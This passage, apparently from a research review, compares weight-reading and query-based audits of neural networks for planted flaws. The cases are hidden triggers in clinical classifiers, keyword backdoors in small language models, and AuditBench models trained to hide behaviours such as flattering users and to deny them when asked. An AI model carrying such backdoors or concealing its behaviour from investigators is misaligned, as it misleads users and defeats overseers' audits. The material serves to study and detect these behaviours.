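In a separate task, Astra had to describe relationships planted in networks of up to 38,401 weights. It recovered them in all 27 runs where it had the weights and all 12 where it had only predictions. Without the tool, it became unreliable on networks of 3,457 weights. Liu and Yang conclude that, at least for these networks, success depended on the ability to compute, not on access to the weights.

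Repairing a network does require its weights. Astra was less successful at this, and a simple script did slightly better. Astra was asked to raise the subgroup's log-odds by 1.6 without changing other patients' log-odds. It raised the subgroup's by about 1.5 but also changed the other patients' by 0.2 on average.

### A trigger confined to rare inputs

*Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks* (Nusrat and Nusrat, 2026) included a much rarer flaw. Its networks, most with 433 parameters, decide whether a radiotherapy planning request needs a physicist's attention. A written four-rule protocol defines the correct answer. The auditor, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, received the protocol and either read the network's weights or queried the network up to 150 times with inputs it designed. It couldn't run code in either case.

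| Planted flaw | Found from weights | Found from queries |
|---|---|---|
| The network ignores one of the four rules | 12 of 12 | 4 of 4 |
| A dose threshold is off by 3 gray | 3 of 3 | 1 of 1 |
| A hidden trigger | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

The trigger affects requests with a structure missing from the patient's scan data and a target volume between 212 and 216 cubic centimetres. The protocol would send such requests to a physicist, but the network often lets them through. They make up about 0.25% of the main pool of random test requests, so 150 random queries would have a 31% chance of including one. If every query had a missing structure, the chance would rise to 85%, but an auditor has no reason to concentrate its queries on those cases. The actual chance of seeing the flaw is lower, because another rule can send the same request to a physicist.

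Reading the weights and sending queries revealed the trigger in different networks. The queries succeeded only partly, because the range of volumes Claude reported was 4.5 times too wide. Reading the weights led to worse mistakes in the other two networks. Claude wrongly declared one of them correct, and in the other it reported a flaw that didn't exist and proposed a repair that made 1,181 correct decisions wrong.

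The auditor with queries and the one with weights found the same number of flaws in the networks they both audited, so the detection counts don't support Liu and Yang's description of the auditor with queries as doing worse. It did locate flaws less exactly. Further testing fully confirmed 5 of 11 claims based on queries, compared with 32 of 38 based on weights (including some by other language models).

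Claude had difficulty with healthy networks when it audited them with access to their weights. Of five, it cleared two confidently and one tentatively, wrongly flagged another as flawed, and never reached a verdict on the fifth. With queries, it correctly cleared the only healthy network it tested.

An ordinary program did better than both. Nusrat and Nusrat compared each network with the protocol on 399,528 requests, all with volumes outside the trigger's range. The trigger networks made 354 to 473 errors, and the healthy ones made at most 3. The comparison takes under a second but requires a written rule for the correct answer, and there is no such rule for a model that predicts death after a stroke.

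The weights determine the trigger completely, as they do the corner in the three-input example, but an auditor may still be unable to find it. Nusrat and Nusrat cite work showing that someone can build a trigger that no efficient inspection of the weights will reveal. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) had similar difficulty with small language models in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*. They trained one model to write gibberish whenever its input contained a certain keyword, then asked Astra to pick it out from a pair by reading the weights without running code. Astra chose correctly in all 10 runs when the poisoned examples were spread through the training data, and in 7 of 10 when they came only at the end. It never identified the keyword or the gibberish. The study did not compare reading the weights with querying the models.

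### Comparisons on language models

The largest comparison of this kind is an audit of language models rather than classifiers. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) trained 56 models to have a hidden behaviour, such as flattering users or favouring one country's interests, and to deny it when asked. Another language model then investigated each of the 56 models 16 times with each set of tools.

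The investigator identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool, which needs only query access. That tool uses another model to write many varied openings for the audited model to continue. Tools that read or alter the audited model's activations raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on some models, but lowered it by almost 4 percentage points on the models with the strongest training against confession.

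The investigator with these tools could still chat with the model, so the extra access itself can't explain the drop. Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools with noisy output can distract the investigator from questions that would have worked.

One of the models gave only positive feedback to users who said they worked at Anthropic, and behaved normally with everyone else. Ordinary chat rarely revealed this, and none of the tools that use activations helped. In one version of the model, the investigator succeeded in 15 of 16 runs when it had the model write the user's messages. Some of these messages claimed that the user worked at Anthropic, which showed the investigator what to test. A classifier that returns only scores can't generate test inputs in this way.

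How researchers plant a behaviour also affects these comparisons. Models trained on documents describing the behaviour were easier to audit than models trained on examples of it. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found that an activation-reading tool recovered planted behaviours better from models that had kept their general abilities after training. They also built models with biases in clinical reasoning, such as recommending lower doses for Asian patients, and success again depended on how well the training had preserved the original model. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that a tool's advantage on planted behaviours may not carry over to ones that arise naturally.
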